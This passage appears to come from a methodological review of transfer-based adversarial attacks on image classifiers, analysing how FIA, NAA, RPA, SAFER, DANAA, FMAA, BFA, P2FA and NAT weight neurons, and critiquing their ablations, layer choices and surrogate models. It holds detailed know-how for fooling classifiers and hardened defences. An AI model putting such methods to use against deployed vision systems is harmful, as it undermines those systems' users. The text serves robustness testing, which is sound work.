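$$\frac{C_j}{a_j(x) - a_j(x')} \approx \sum_{m=1}^{n} s_{jm} \, u_j(x_m), \qquad s_{jm} = \frac{a_j(x_m) - a_j(x_{m-1})}{a_j(x) - a_j(x')} .$$

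The shares $s_{jm}$ add up to one, so the exact weight is also an average of the gradients, with each gradient weighted in proportion to how much the neuron changed at that step. A share can be negative if the activation moves backwards for a while. NAA gives every gradient the same share, $1/n$.

In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, the target has the earlier layers, which produce the shares, but not the later layers, which produce the gradients. NAA drops the information that would carry over to the target and keeps the part that might not, so their example doesn't support their conclusion.

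Whether the local model's exact weight or NAA's weight is closer to the target's exact weight depends on the target. In the two-neuron example, the local model's exact weight for the first neuron is 1 and NAA's is 1.33. Suppose a target has the same two neurons, but its output rises by 2 for each unit of $a_1$ and never saturates. Its exact weight would be 2, so NAA's weight is closer. If the output instead stops rising once $a_1$ reaches 0.25, the target's exact weight would be 0.5, so the local model's exact weight is closer.

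A better argument for NAA's weights is that they rest on more gradients. If a neuron changes in only 3 of the 30 steps, its exact weight depends on only 3 gradients, while NAA averages all 30. If each gradient contained an independent error specific to the local model, and the neuron changed equally in those 3 steps, the error in the exact weight would be about 3.2 times as large as in NAA's average. NAA's approximation would then add a systematic error but reduce the random one, which can be worthwhile. But pictures at neighbouring brightness levels are nearly identical, so their gradients probably share much of their error, and averaging more of them would help less than this figure suggests.

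The transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, which Zhang and colleagues cite as partial support, also fits their scenario poorly. Inception-v4 has different early layers and was trained separately, so it isn't Inception-v3 with new later layers.

### An experiment on the assumption

The basic comparison, described at the end of the previous section, is between NAA with its own weights and NAA with exact ones. It needs no extra gradients, because a single run over the 30 pictures provides the gradients and activations for both sets of weights. The pictures should contain no random noise, so that the change in activation between neighbouring pictures reflects only the change in brightness.

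The first thing to measure is the covariance. If the two sets of weights are nearly proportional on real images, the two attacks will produce nearly the same adversarial examples, and the assumption can make little difference. Neurons whose activation hardly differs between the black and clean images can keep NAA's weight in both attacks.

If the weights do differ, the tester can add the covariance back gradually:

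$$w_j(\lambda) = \mathrm{IA}_j + \lambda \left( \frac{C_j}{a_j(x) - a_j(x')} - \mathrm{IA}_j \right) .$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is NAA, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the exact weight. If the covariance causes overfitting, then as $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 the attack should get stronger on the local model and weaker on the others. A run at $\lambda = -1$ would also be informative, since it shifts the NAA weights as far as $\lambda = 1$ does, but in the opposite direction. If the attack transferred better there than at $\lambda = 0$, the benefit would have to come from giving more weight to gradients on pictures where the neuron changes little, not from the absence of covariance.

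Lower transfer at $\lambda = 1$ could come from overfitting, but the correction might also just add noise to the weights. A control could assign corrections of the same sizes to neurons at random. If the exact weights transferred worse than NAA's and the shuffled weights transferred just as badly, noise would be the simpler explanation.

White-box success rates are of little use for detecting overfitting here because NAA already succeeds on nearly every image. A difference would be easier to detect in the drop in the true-class logit, or in the success rate at a smaller perturbation budget.

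One could test the scenario Zhang and colleagues describe by copying Inception-v3 up to Mixed_5b, freezing those layers and training new later layers from several random starting points. If their argument is right, NAA's weights should beat the exact ones on these networks. Retraining on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so a first test might use smaller networks and images. The tester should then repeat the comparison on independently trained targets, such as those in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, which includes convolutional networks, vision transformers and five defences.

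Both attacks should use the same 1,000 images, so that the tester can count how often one succeeds where the other fails. If exactly one attack succeeds on 100 of them, the standard error of the difference between the success rates is about one percentage point, and a gap of less than two points could easily be due to chance.

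## Changing the images or the path behind the weights

FIA and NAA lower the same weighted sum of activations and differ only in the gradients they average. Most of their successors also keep this sum. RPA and SAFER alter the copies of the image in new ways, DANAA takes gradients along a different path, and FMAA and BFA take them from images that an attack has already changed.

Developers usually credit a gain to weights that identify the important features better. But new images could also help just because their gradients differ more from one another. Suppose each gradient contains an error peculiar to the local model, with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors in any two copies have correlation $\rho$. The average over $N$ copies then has an error variance of

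$$\sigma^2 \Big( \rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{N} \Big) .$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, going from 30 copies to 60 lowers the variance of the averaged weights only from $0.517\,\sigma^2$ to $0.508\,\sigma^2$. Keeping 30 copies but varying them more, so that $\rho$ falls to 0.2, lowers it to $0.227\,\sigma^2$. An attacker can therefore get much steadier weights without a better attribution method.

One could test the weights directly by disturbing the local model's feature map in many small ways and measuring how well the weighted sum predicts the change in the true-class logit. The RPA, SAFER and DANAA papers rely on success rates instead, so interpreting their results requires knowing exactly what each ablation changes.

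### Patches instead of pixels

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022) introduced the Random Patch Attack (RPA) in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Random Patch*. They object that FIA blacks out pixels one at a time. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so nearly everything is still visible in a copy with scattered gaps, and the gaps add noise of their own. At a drop probability of 0.3, FIA has practically no chance of blacking out every value in a given 7 by 7 patch.

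The attacker computes RPA's weights as follows.

1. Start with a mask of ones, the size of the image, and divide it into patches of $n$ by $n$ pixels.
2. Pick a random 30% of the patches (20% for hardened targets and vision transformers) and replace their entries with random numbers between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the image by the mask and take the gradient of the true-class logit at the chosen layer.
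4. Repeat this for 60 copies, with $n$ alternating between 1, 3, 5 and 7, then add up the gradients and normalise the sum.

The rest of the attack is the same as FIA. The random numbers darken a patch by half on average, so a copy loses about 15% of its brightness, compared with 30% in FIA. The printed algorithm doesn't specify whether a patch gets one random number or each pixel gets its own. If each pixel gets its own, the patches would contain the pixel noise that RPA is meant to avoid, so it's worth checking the published code before reimplementing the attack.

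The key ablation varies the patch sizes, with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the local model. Zhang, Tan and colleagues started with single pixels, then added patches of 3, 5 and 7 in turn, and the full set of four sizes transferred best. This is good evidence that patches help, but it doesn't show whether their size or their variety is responsible, because each step that added a larger patch also increased the number of sizes. A run with only 7 by 7 patches would help to separate the two.

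The comparison with FIA is less controlled, because RPA averaged 60 copies and FIA 30. With Inception-v3 as the source model, RPA led by 4.7 points on Inception-ResNet-v2 and 3.4 on VGG-16. When Luo and colleagues ran both attacks with 30 copies, RPA led by 2.3 points on Inception-ResNet-v2 and 4.3 on VGG-16, so the extra copies don't seem to explain most of the gain.

Wei and Zhao (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Learnable Patch-wise Masks*, place the patches deliberately. They argue that overfitting comes largely from regions that are distinctive only to the local model, so they hide those regions while computing the perturbation. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, their attack succeeded on 61.5% of images when transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, compared with 57.9% for MI-FGSM. The gain is small given that the method searches for model-specific regions,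 but the attack uses the output loss, so it isn't directly comparable with RPA.

### Blocks from other images and a mixed spectrum

SAFER, proposed by Luo and colleagues in 2025, alters each copy twice. The first alteration, BlockMix, divides the image into a 5 by 5 grid. Each block has a 10% chance of being replaced by the block in the same position from a photograph of another category.

The second alteration, Self-Mix, uses the discrete cosine transform, written $\mathcal{D}$, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe broad shapes and high frequencies describe edges and textures. The attacker rotates the array of frequency coefficients by a random angle $\beta$ of up to 45 degrees either way, adds a fraction $\mu$ of the result to the original coefficients, and transforms back:

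$$x_S = \mathcal{D}^{-1}\big[ \mathcal{D}(x_B) + \mu \cdot \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}(x_B), \beta) \big], \qquad \mu = 0.4 .$$

Here $x_B$ is the output of BlockMix and $\mathcal{R}$ is the rotation. The attacker averages the gradients over 30 such copies and continues as in FIA.

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier attacks mainly disturb the "semantic" content of an image, which lies in the low frequencies, although convolutional networks rely heavily on high-frequency detail. Their claim about earlier attacks is doubtful, because NAA's dimming scales every frequency by the same factor and FIA's independent pixel masks add noise across the whole spectrum.

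To test the idea, they added random noise to a square in the high-frequency corner of the spectrum before computing the weights. Success on seven unseen targets rose as the square grew from 40 to 140 to 240 coefficients on a side. But the smallest square covers about 2% of the spectrum and the largest 64%, so the amount of noise grew with the range of frequencies. Noise of matched strength at low frequencies would have been a useful control.

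The main ablation switches the two alterations on and off. These are success rates in percent, from Inception-v3:

| Alterations | Inception-v4 | VGG-16 | Inc-v3<sub>ens3</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41.8 | 38.9 | 14.8 |
| BlockMix only | 69.7 | 61.6 | 32.6 |
| Self-Mix only | 78.9 | 70.9 | 47.9 |
| Both | 86.5 | 77.5 | 52.5 |

The first row is a poor baseline. Its figures nearly match those for plain MI-FGSM in the same paper, so this version apparently doesn't attack a middle layer. The gain in the other rows therefore includes the effect of switching to a weighted feature loss. FIA is a better baseline. Neither alteration alone beats it on any of the four ordinary targets, though Self-Mix alone beats it on the three ensemble-trained targets.

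BlockMix alone does worst, and it probably also varies the copies least. It replaces 2.5 of the 25 blocks on average and leaves about two of the 30 copies untouched. The combination varies them most and does best. This is consistent with variety being the cause, but it also fits the paper's explanation that an attack should balance semantic features and "abstract" ones such as texture. However, Luo and colleagues apply that explanation inconsistently. They first warn that Self-Mix alone would favour the abstract features, then read the ablation as showing that it favours the semantic ones.

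(The printed algorithm also has two traps. It uses $\mu$ both for the momentum decay of 1 and for the mixing strength of 0.4. It also takes the gradient of the loss and then lowers the weighted sum, without the reversal of sign that cross-entropy requires.)

*Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also averages over two kinds of copies, some dimmed and some with altered frequencies. In its ablation, the dimmed copies alone lowered the mean accuracy of six detectors to 36.1%, and the frequency-altered copies alone lowered it to 34.9%. Using both lowered it to 34.4%, half a point below the result with frequency-altered copies alone.

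### An adversarial path

DANAA, by Jin and colleagues, keeps NAA's approximation but abandons the straight line from the black image. The path starts at the clean image $x_0$ and moves by

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{ x_k + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x N(x_k)) + \xi_k \big\},$$

where $N$ is the network's output, $\eta$ is a step size of 0.0025, and $\xi_k$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. At each picture the attacker computes the gradient of $N$ at the chosen layer and adds it to a running total. A neuron's attribution is the change in its activation multiplied by that total. As in NAA, the attack weights are just the summed gradients.

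Jin and colleagues call $N$ the output, but their path and their final attack both move in the direction that increases $N$. This makes sense only if $N$ is a loss, since raising the true-class score would strengthen the correct answer.

DANAA's path arguably gives better weights. NAA samples pictures down to near-black, far outside the perturbation budget, while DANAA samples pictures in the region where the attack will operate. NAA can therefore give weight to a neuron that stays saturated throughout the budget, as in the earlier example with $\min(a, 5)$, even though changing that neuron within the budget has no effect. On DANAA's path the gradient for such a neuron is zero at every picture, so the neuron gets zero weight.

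However, the chosen settings make the path look much more like random noise than an attack. If $\eta$ and the noise are in the same units, as they are in the formula, the standard deviation of the noise is 100 times the size of the gradient step. A single draw of noise, starting from the clean image, would move about 80% of the pixel values to the limit set by the budget of 16, which is about 0.063 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. DANAA would then average gradients over very noisy copies of the picture, and the direction of the path would hardly matter.

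Jin and colleagues tried step sizes from 0.00025 to 0.25 and found that 0.0025 worked best on nearly all models. They also varied the noise from 0.2 to 0.4. Neither test isolates the effect of the path. That would take one run with noise alone and another with gradient steps alone. Because 0.0025 worked better than 0.00025, there is some evidence that direction matters, but both steps are much smaller than the noise, so the difference could also be chance.

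The best noise level was higher for ordinary targets than for hardened ones. The same is true of FIA's drop probability and SAFER's mixing strength. Because the pattern recurs across three different alterations, it probably reflects a real difference in which features the two kinds of target rely on. A tester can therefore expect a setting tuned on one kind to be wrong for the other.

With Inception-v3 as the local model, DANAA beat NAA on all eight unseen targets. Its lead was 3.8 points on Inception-v4 and reached 9.0 on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2. However, DANAA took 15 attack steps of 1.07 instead of the usual ten of 1.6, and it is unclear whether the other attacks did the same. The experiments therefore don't support the claim that DANAA's gain came from a more accurate estimate of neuron importance.

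### Weights from images already under attack

FIA keeps its weights fixed. FMAA, from *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack* (2022), recomputes them as the attack proceeds and blends in the earlier ones. In outline, and leaving out the scaling, the weights at step $t$ are

$$w_t = \beta \, w_{t-1} + \sum_{n=1}^{N} G(x^{adv}_t \odot M_n) ,$$

where $G$ is the gradient at the chosen layer, $M_n$ is a random mask as in FIA, and $\beta$ sets how long old weights last.

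For example, suppose the local model's true-class logit is the larger of two activations, A and B, which are 5 and 3 on the clean image. The gradient is 1 for A and 0 for B, so unless the masks sometimes push A below B, FIA's attacker lowers A and ignores B. Once A falls below 3, the logit depends only on B, so lowering A further doesn't change it. FMAA's attacker would now get a gradient of 1 for B and start lowering it too. Of the two attacks, only FMAA's would harm a target model that relies solely on B.

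The paper's results against hardened targets come from attacking four local models at once, two ResNets and two VGG networks. FIA's success rates ranged from 82.5% to 93.5% over five targets, and FMAA's from 93.2% to 97.1%. The largest gap between them, 10.7 points, was on IncRes-v2<sub>ens</sub>. In the same test, DIM, which uses no neuron weights and attacks the output loss on randomly resized and padded images, beat FIA on all five targets. FMAA beat DIM by a modest 3 to 4.5 points.

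FMAA needs nearly eight times as many gradient computations as FIA. Extra masked copies alone are unlikely to explain the gain, since FIA's results had nearly levelled off by 30 copies. But FMAA's gradients also come from ten stages of the attack, which makes them both more varied and more up to date. To separate these two explanations, one could save the weights from FMAA's last step and restart the attack from the clean image with those weights fixed. If the restarted attack transferred equally well, the benefit would come from which images go into the average, and updating the weights during the attack would be unnecessary.

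BFA, the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack, is close to this design. According to Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the attacker runs an ordinary iterated gradient attack and computes the weights on the intermediate images to suppress features specific to the local model. An attack on the output tends to damage those features first, so later gradients should favour the features the network still relies on, as with neuron B in the example. BFA also changes FIA's loss to treat positive and negative factors separately.

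BFA did very well in the benchmark. With ResNet-50 as the local model, its success rate against VGG-16 was 94.1%, compared with 71.2% for FIA. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the separation of positive and negative factors, but the benchmark doesn't include BFA with only one of its two changes.

The images may matter more. NAA's loss also allows separate treatment, but equal treatment transferred best when Zhang and colleagues tuned it. BFA's form of separation may be better than theirs, but testing BFA with FIA's plain weighted sum would quickly settle the question.

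If intermediate attack images are the cause, this would be a better argument for attribution than the others offer. The gradients would be more varied, but specifically towards features that remain after the ones the local model relies on most are gone. A good control would add random perturbations of the same size to the clean image and average over those copies instead. If that worked equally well, variety alone would be enough to explain the effect.

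### Using the weights differently

The Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA) uses importance scores differently from FIA, which changes features only indirectly, by changing pixels. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker in P2FA perturbs the features directly several times, guided by their importance, and then inverts the result by searching for pixels that would produce those features.

This resembles ILA, except that ILA takes its guide from an earlier attack. In both methods, the perturbation budget restricts the pixels, so there may be no permitted image with the desired features, in which case the attacker has to use the permitted image whose features are closest.

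In the benchmark, P2FA reached 97.9% on VGG-16 and 84.0% on Inception-v3, where it more than doubled FIA's rate. It did better than BFA on VGG-16 but worse on the vision transformer ViT (43.7% against 52.7%). P2FA's large gains over FIA don't show that its attribution is better, because it also uses its scores differently. One could test the two changes separately by using FIA's weights in P2FA's procedure and P2FA's scores in FIA's loss. If P2FA still did well with FIA's weights, the gain would be due to the way it moves the features.

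In the Multi-Feature Attention Attack (MFAA), the attacker gathers gradients recursively from deeper layers to shallower ones, combines them into guidance maps, and disturbs the combined result step by step. Using several layers may make the attack less dependent on picking the right one.

The extra layers add less independent information than they might seem to, however. By the chain rule, for a deeper layer $l$ and a shallower layer $k$ on the same path through the network,

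$$\frac{\partial Z_y}{\partial F_k} = \Big( \frac{\partial F_l}{\partial F_k} \Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial Z_y}{\partial F_l} .$$

The shallow gradient is the deep gradient passed back through the layers in between. If the deep gradient contains an error specific to the local model, that error carries over to the shallow one. The gradients gathered from different layers are therefore not independent estimates. To show that combining them helps, MFAA would need to be compared with its best single layer at the same number of gradient computations.

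### One generator for each channel

NAT, the Neuron Attack for Transferability (Nakka and Alahi, 2025), uses no attribution weights. It uses a generator, a second network trained on many images to produce a perturbation in a single pass. Training the generator takes a long time, but the attacker then needs no gradients for each new image.

Two earlier generators, LTP and BIA, learn to disturb a whole middle layer. LTP maximises the squared distance between clean and adversarial features, and BIA minimises their cosine similarity. Nakka and Alahi noticed that each generator produces nearly the same pattern for every input. When they measured LTP's effect on the 512 channels of a layer in VGG-16, one channel changed a great deal, a handful changed moderately, and 424 (83%) hardly changed. The eight most disturbed channels all responded to circular textures, which filled the perturbations. The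 success of such an attack depends on whether the target model also relies on circular textures.

Their remedy is to train a separate generator $G_j$ for each channel $j$, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(G_j) = - \big\| f_l^{\,j}(x) - f_l^{\,j}(G_j(x)) \big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $f_l^{\,j}$ is the activation map of channel $j$ in layer $l$. They first trained all 512 generators briefly, on about 3% of the ImageNet training set. At 15 minutes each, this comes to 128 hours. They then ranked the generators by how well they transferred to DenseNet121 and trained the best 40 in full.

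The tests of NAT used 5,000 images and 41 targets, with a perturbation budget of 10 instead of the usual 16. The figures are the average percentage of images whose predicted label changed. When an image gets several tries, it counts as a success if any perturbation changes the label.

| Targets | Best layer-wide generator | NAT, 1 try | NAT, 10 tries | NAT, 40 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 71.5 (LTP) | 84.0 | 93.9 | 96.2 |
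| 7 vision transformers | 18.9 (BIA) | 25.0 | 44.9 | 53.5 |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 35.4 (LTP) | 53.6 | 74.1 | 79.1 |

Only the one-try column is comparable with the rival methods, because each of those had a single generator and so a single attempt. With more tries, the attacker must also learn from the target which image worked, which makes the method a query-based attack. On classifiers of birds, aircraft and cars, one try reduced average accuracy to 40.9%, compared with 44.1% for the best rival method.

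Even the one-try comparison favours NAT somewhat, because its generator was the best of 512 candidates on DenseNet121, which is also one of the 16 convolutional targets. When Nakka and Alahi repeated the selection using only VGG-16, the local model, the 40-try averages fell by about two points at most. That is reassuring, but the choice of generator matters least when the attacker can use all 40. The one-try rate after selection on VGG-16 would be more useful. A stricter control would train many layer-wide generators from different random starts and pick the best in the same way.

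NAT's finding about neglected channels may not apply to FIA and its successors. LTP's squared distance favours large changes in a few channels, since moving one channel by 10 adds 100 to the loss, while moving ten channels by 1 each adds 10. In a weighted sum like FIA's, both changes count the same if the weights are equal. Squaring can't be the whole explanation, because BIA's cosine loss led to similar patterns. Another likely cause is that these methods train one generator for all images, whereas FIA optimises each image separately. Measuring how many channels FIA disturbs would take little effort and would show whether it has the same problem.

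NAT also allows a test of attribution that the other methods don't. It ranks channels by how well attacking each one transfers, which attribution-based weights are supposed to predict. One could compute FIA's or NAA's weights for the same 512 channels, averaged over many images, and compare the two rankings. A strong correlation would mean that attribution on the local model finds the channels worth attacking. If there were no correlation, the gains from better weights would need another explanation, most obviously more varied gradients.

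## Choosing the local model, the layer and the methods to combine

Besides a way of weighting neurons, a tester has to choose a layer, a local model and any other methods to combine with the attack. These choices can change the success rate more than the weighting does, so the tester should fix them before comparing weightings.

### Which layer to attack

When Zhang and colleagues ran NAA on different layers of Inception-v3, attacks on the middle layers 4a and 5b transferred best, in line with FIA's layer test. Attacks on the deeper layers 6a and 7a did best only against Inception-v3 itself. Luo and colleagues found that SAFER's success similarly rose and then fell with layer depth, but the peak depended on the target. Success fell slightly beyond layer 4a on adversarially trained targets, but fell clearly only beyond 6a on ordinary ones. They chose Mixed_5b as a compromise, the same layer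 that FIA and NAA use.

Deep layers probably do well on the local model because an attack on them is close to an attack on the output. In these networks, the true-class logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the last feature layer,

$$Z_y = \sum_j v_j \, a_j + b ,$$

so the gradient for neuron $j$ is $v_j$ whatever the image. FIA's averaged weights are then proportional to $v_j$, and lowering the weighted sum is the same as lowering $Z_y$. At that layer, FIA is just an attack on the logit with momentum, and it probably transfers about as poorly as one.

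A tester who picks the layer by white-box success will therefore tend to pick one that is too deep. Nor is it enough to count to the halfway point, because the "middle" layers that Wang and colleagues attacked lie at quite different depths:

| Local model | Layer | Position in the network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Conv3_3 | seventh of 13 convolutions |
| Inception-v3 | Mixed_5b | first of 11 Inception blocks |
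| ResNet-152 | end of block 2 | after 11 of 50 residual units |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Conv2d_4a | before the first of 40 residual units |

The safest way to choose a layer is to use validation models that are neither the local model nor final targets. The tester attacks several layers, measures transfer to the validation models on a separate set of images, and fixes the best layer before running the final test. The validation models should come from different families than the final targets. If the final targets include an adversarially trained model, the validation models should too, because SAFER's best layer differed between normally and adversarially trained models.

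Wang and colleagues shortlisted a few middle layers and chose the final one "according to the empirical results", but they don't mention separate validation models. Choosing the layer on the final targets inflates the results. Suppose attacks on layer X succeed 80% of the time against an ordinary target and 40% against a hardened one, while attacks on layer Y succeed 72% and 48% of the time. A tester who picks the best layer for each target reports 80% and 48%, although neither layer's adversarial examples achieve both rates.

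Chance can also inflate the score of the best-scoring layer. If five layers all had a true success rate of 70%, the highest-scoring one would score about 1.7 percentage points too high on average in a test with 1,000 images, assuming independent errors. This is about the size of NAA's lead over FIA on Inception-v4. The inflation is smaller if every layer is tested on the same images.

Reusing a published layer avoids new tuning, but the original developers may have picked that layer for its results on the same standard target models. Reusing it also favours the method they tuned it for. A fairer comparison gives every method the same shortlist of layers and the same validation models.

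### Which local model to use

In Wang and colleagues' tests, FIA fooled every unseen ordinary target on more than 90% of the images when VGG-16 was the local model. Momentum alone improved as well. These are the success rates in percent:

| Tested model | MI-FGSM from Inception-v3 | FIA from Inception-v3 | MI-FGSM from VGG-16 | FIA from VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 41.6 | 83.5 | 81.1 | 95.6 |
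| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 38.8 | 80.6 | 74.6 | 92.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 33.1 | 70.4 | 89.3 | 97.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.7 | 64.9 | 84.4 | 95.3 |
| VGG-19 | 38.3 | 73.3 | 96.5 | 99.6 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 22.9 | 54.5 | 64.3 | 87.8 |

Changing the local model often helped more than adding the weights. Plain momentum attacks made on VGG-16 beat FIA attacks made on Inception-v3 on three of the five ordinary targets in the table and on all five adversarially trained targets in the paper.

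Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller or less complicated models transfer better if their accuracy is similar. They reason that a larger model gives the attacker a larger search space, which makes local optima harder to avoid. But VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters, more than twice as many as ResNet-152, so it is smaller only in having fewer layers and a simpler layout. The attacker also searches over pixels, whose number doesn't depend on the size of the network. A deep network might still have a rougher loss surface, which would be consistent with their point about local optima.

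The results from the other local models don't vary consistently with depth either. FIA fooled VGG-16 on 91.5% of the images when it used ResNet-152 as the local model, compared with 71.4% when it used the much shallower Inception-v3.

Later work gives little support for choosing a local model by size alone. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) compares five local models on eleven targets and finds that deeper or more complex models do not always transfer better. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of commercial cloud classifiers, found that a local model of suitable depth could outperform both simpler and deeper ones. It also found no dominant architecture, whereas earlier laboratory results favoured VGG. VGG-16's advantage may therefore be specific to the usual ImageNet targets.

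The amount of training the local model receives also affects transfer. In tests on CIFAR-10, *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that attacks made on undertrained local models transferred much better than attacks made on fully trained ones. Architecture and parameter count do not easily explain this difference, since training changes neither.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, offer a more useful account based on two properties of the local model. One is gradient similarity, the cosine between the local model's and the target's loss gradients for the same image. If an attacker moves a short distance $\epsilon$ along the local model's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

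$$\epsilon \, \big\| \nabla_x \ell_G \big\|_2 \, \cos\!\big( \nabla_x \ell_F , \nabla_x \ell_G \big) ,$$

where $\ell_F$ is the local model's loss and $\ell_G$ the target's. With a cosine of 0.1, the attack has a tenth of the effect of a direct attack of the same length. The other property is smoothness, meaning that the gradient changes little as the image changes. They measure it by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

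Smoothness and gradient similarity can conflict. Zhang, Hu and colleagues adversarially trained local models with different perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. Transfer improved with a small budget but worsened with a large one. As the budget grew, the models became smoother, but their gradients became less similar to those of the target models. Common forms of data augmentation, such as pasting parts of one image into another, also reduced gradient similarity and worsened transfer.

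VGG-16 might have a smoother loss or more typical gradients than the Inception networks, but Wang and colleagues measured neither. A tester could measure gradient similarity on the validation models.

Because of the effect of augmentation, an architecture's name is also not enough to identify a local model. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues note that torchvision's newer ResNet weights were trained with stronger augmentation and are more robust, and they recommend using them. If Zhang, Hu and colleagues' result carries over, a ResNet-50 with the new weights could be a poorer local model than one with the old weights, so a report should state the exact weights.

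A similar problem may affect VGG-16. In Luo and colleagues' rerun, FIA from VGG-16 reached 86.6% on IncRes-v2<sub>ens</sub>, compared with 70.8% in the original paper. MI-FGSM rose by about as much, from 45.0% to 62.2%, so the difference probably comes from the network weights or image processing rather than FIA.

The local model can even change which weighting transfers better. In the same rerun, NAA beat FIA on all seven unseen targets when the local model was Inception-v4 or ResNet-152, but lost on all seven, mostly by 1 to 4 points, when it was VGG-16. A comparison of weightings therefore needs several local models from different families. Someone measuring a classifier's robustness should instead use the local model whose attacks transfer best to the validation models, since weaker attacks would make the classifier look safer than it is.

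*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that, at the usual budget of 16, the choice of local model alone can produce a high success rate. The paper also includes targeted attacks at the same budget and an overly strict stress test at a budget of 4. Such tests would be useful when VGG-16 is the local model, because FIA's success rate against ordinary target models then has almost no room to improve.

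### Transformers as local models

A vision transformer represents an image as a set of tokens instead of the kind of feature map that FIA and NAA use. ViT-B/16, a common version, cuts a 224×224-pixel image into 196 patches and represents each as a token, a vector of 768 numbers. It adds a class token, which the classifier uses to predict the label. Each of its 12 blocks mixes information between the tokens through attention, then processes each token separately with a small network called an MLP.

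The natural equivalent of a neuron is one number in one token after a given block, which gives 197 × 768 = 151,296 neurons. This count is the same after every block, so changes in resolution can't be used to separate early, middle and late stages. Other transformers have different layouts. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes an attack that appends extra tokens to ViT's sequence. The attack has to be adapted for the transformer PiT, which arranges its tokens in a square.

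Inside a block, the attacker can also choose which kind of feature to use. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) lists four for each patch: the output token and the query, key and value vectors that attention computes from the incoming token. Queries and keys determine how strongly tokens influence each other, and values carry the information that passes between them.

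For NAA, a block's output tokens are a safer choice than its queries, keys and values. Attributions to all the output tokens add up to the full change in output, but those to the queries, keys and values don't, because a skip connection carries each incoming token around the attention step and adds it back afterwards.

If the classifier reads only the class token, the patch tokens leaving the last block have no effect on the logit, so their gradients are zero. FIA would then give a nonzero weight to at most 768 of the 151,296 neurons. An earlier block avoids this because later attention steps pass information from the patch tokens to the class token.

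*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compares attacks on different layers of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. Attacks on the last layer did the most damage and attacks on middle layers the least, whether the attacker disturbed the class token or the patch tokens. The test doesn't show which layer transfers best, because it measured damage through a classifier and a segmentation model that both used the output of DINOv2's own last layer. It corresponds to the white-box test in which NAA also did best on deep layers, so it need not contradict the results from Inception-v3.

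The FIA, NAA and SAFER papers use only convolutional networks as local models, so their layer tests give no guidance for transformers. The 2026 benchmark includes one related attack without neuron weights, FDAP, which makes the features in ViT's middle layers more alike. Its images fooled VGG-16 66.4% of the time and PiT 42.0% of the time. TGR, which scales down and masks extreme gradients inside ViT, reached 80.3% and 61.3%. FDAP's result doesn't rule out middle layers, since its loss doesn't take into account what each neuron does.

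*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) shows that randomly dropping a few attention blocks from the local model improves MI-FGSM's average transfer across 13 targets. An attacker could average FIA's gradients over such reduced networks as well as over masked images. Dropping blocks would vary the gradients without altering the image, but its combination with FIA would need to be tested separately.

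### Adding transformations

An attacker can run FIA or NAA together with methods that change how each step computes or applies the gradient.

DIM usually applies random resizing and padding with a probability of 0.7 at each step. TIM blurs the gradient so that the adversarial image should still work if shifted slightly. Wang and colleagues used a blurring kernel 15 pixels wide. PIM, which the benchmark calls PI-FGSM, takes larger steps and passes any change that exceeds a pixel's perturbation budget to neighbouring pixels. It changes the update rather than the input, although Zhang and colleagues group it with input transformations.

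Combining DIM with fixed neuron weights can misalign the weights with the features. In Inception-v3, Mixed_5b is 35 positions wide, so each position corresponds to about 8.5 pixels of a 299-pixel-wide image. If DIM shifts the image by 17 pixels, the features move by two positions, but weights computed on the unshifted image do not move. An implementation could shift the weights too, or compute new ones for the transformed image.

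Even so, adding DIM and PIM helped NAA in Zhang and colleagues' tests. These are the success rates in percent from Inception-v3, where "combined" means with both additions:

| Tested model | NAA alone | MI-FGSM combined | FIA combined | NAA combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 85.0 | 70.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 82.4 | 67.6 | 86.1 | 88.4 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 77.1 | 53.6 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
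| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 61.5 | 31.0 | 59.8 | 67.9 |
| IncRes-v2<sub>ens</sub> | 31.5 | 9.3 | 21.5 | 33.8 |

With the additions, NAA's lead over momentum on Inception-v4 shrank from 43.9 points to 19.4, partly because there was less room for improvement. Switching from momentum to NAA removed about 75% of the failures without the additions and about 65% with them. The effects of the weights and the transformations therefore overlap somewhat, but each adds something. NAA also kept its lead over FIA.

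(One entry in the same results looks like a misprint. From Inception-v4, adding DIM and PIM apparently raised NAA from 56.0% to 87.9% on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, while its gains on the other adversarially trained targets were between 3 and 9 points.)

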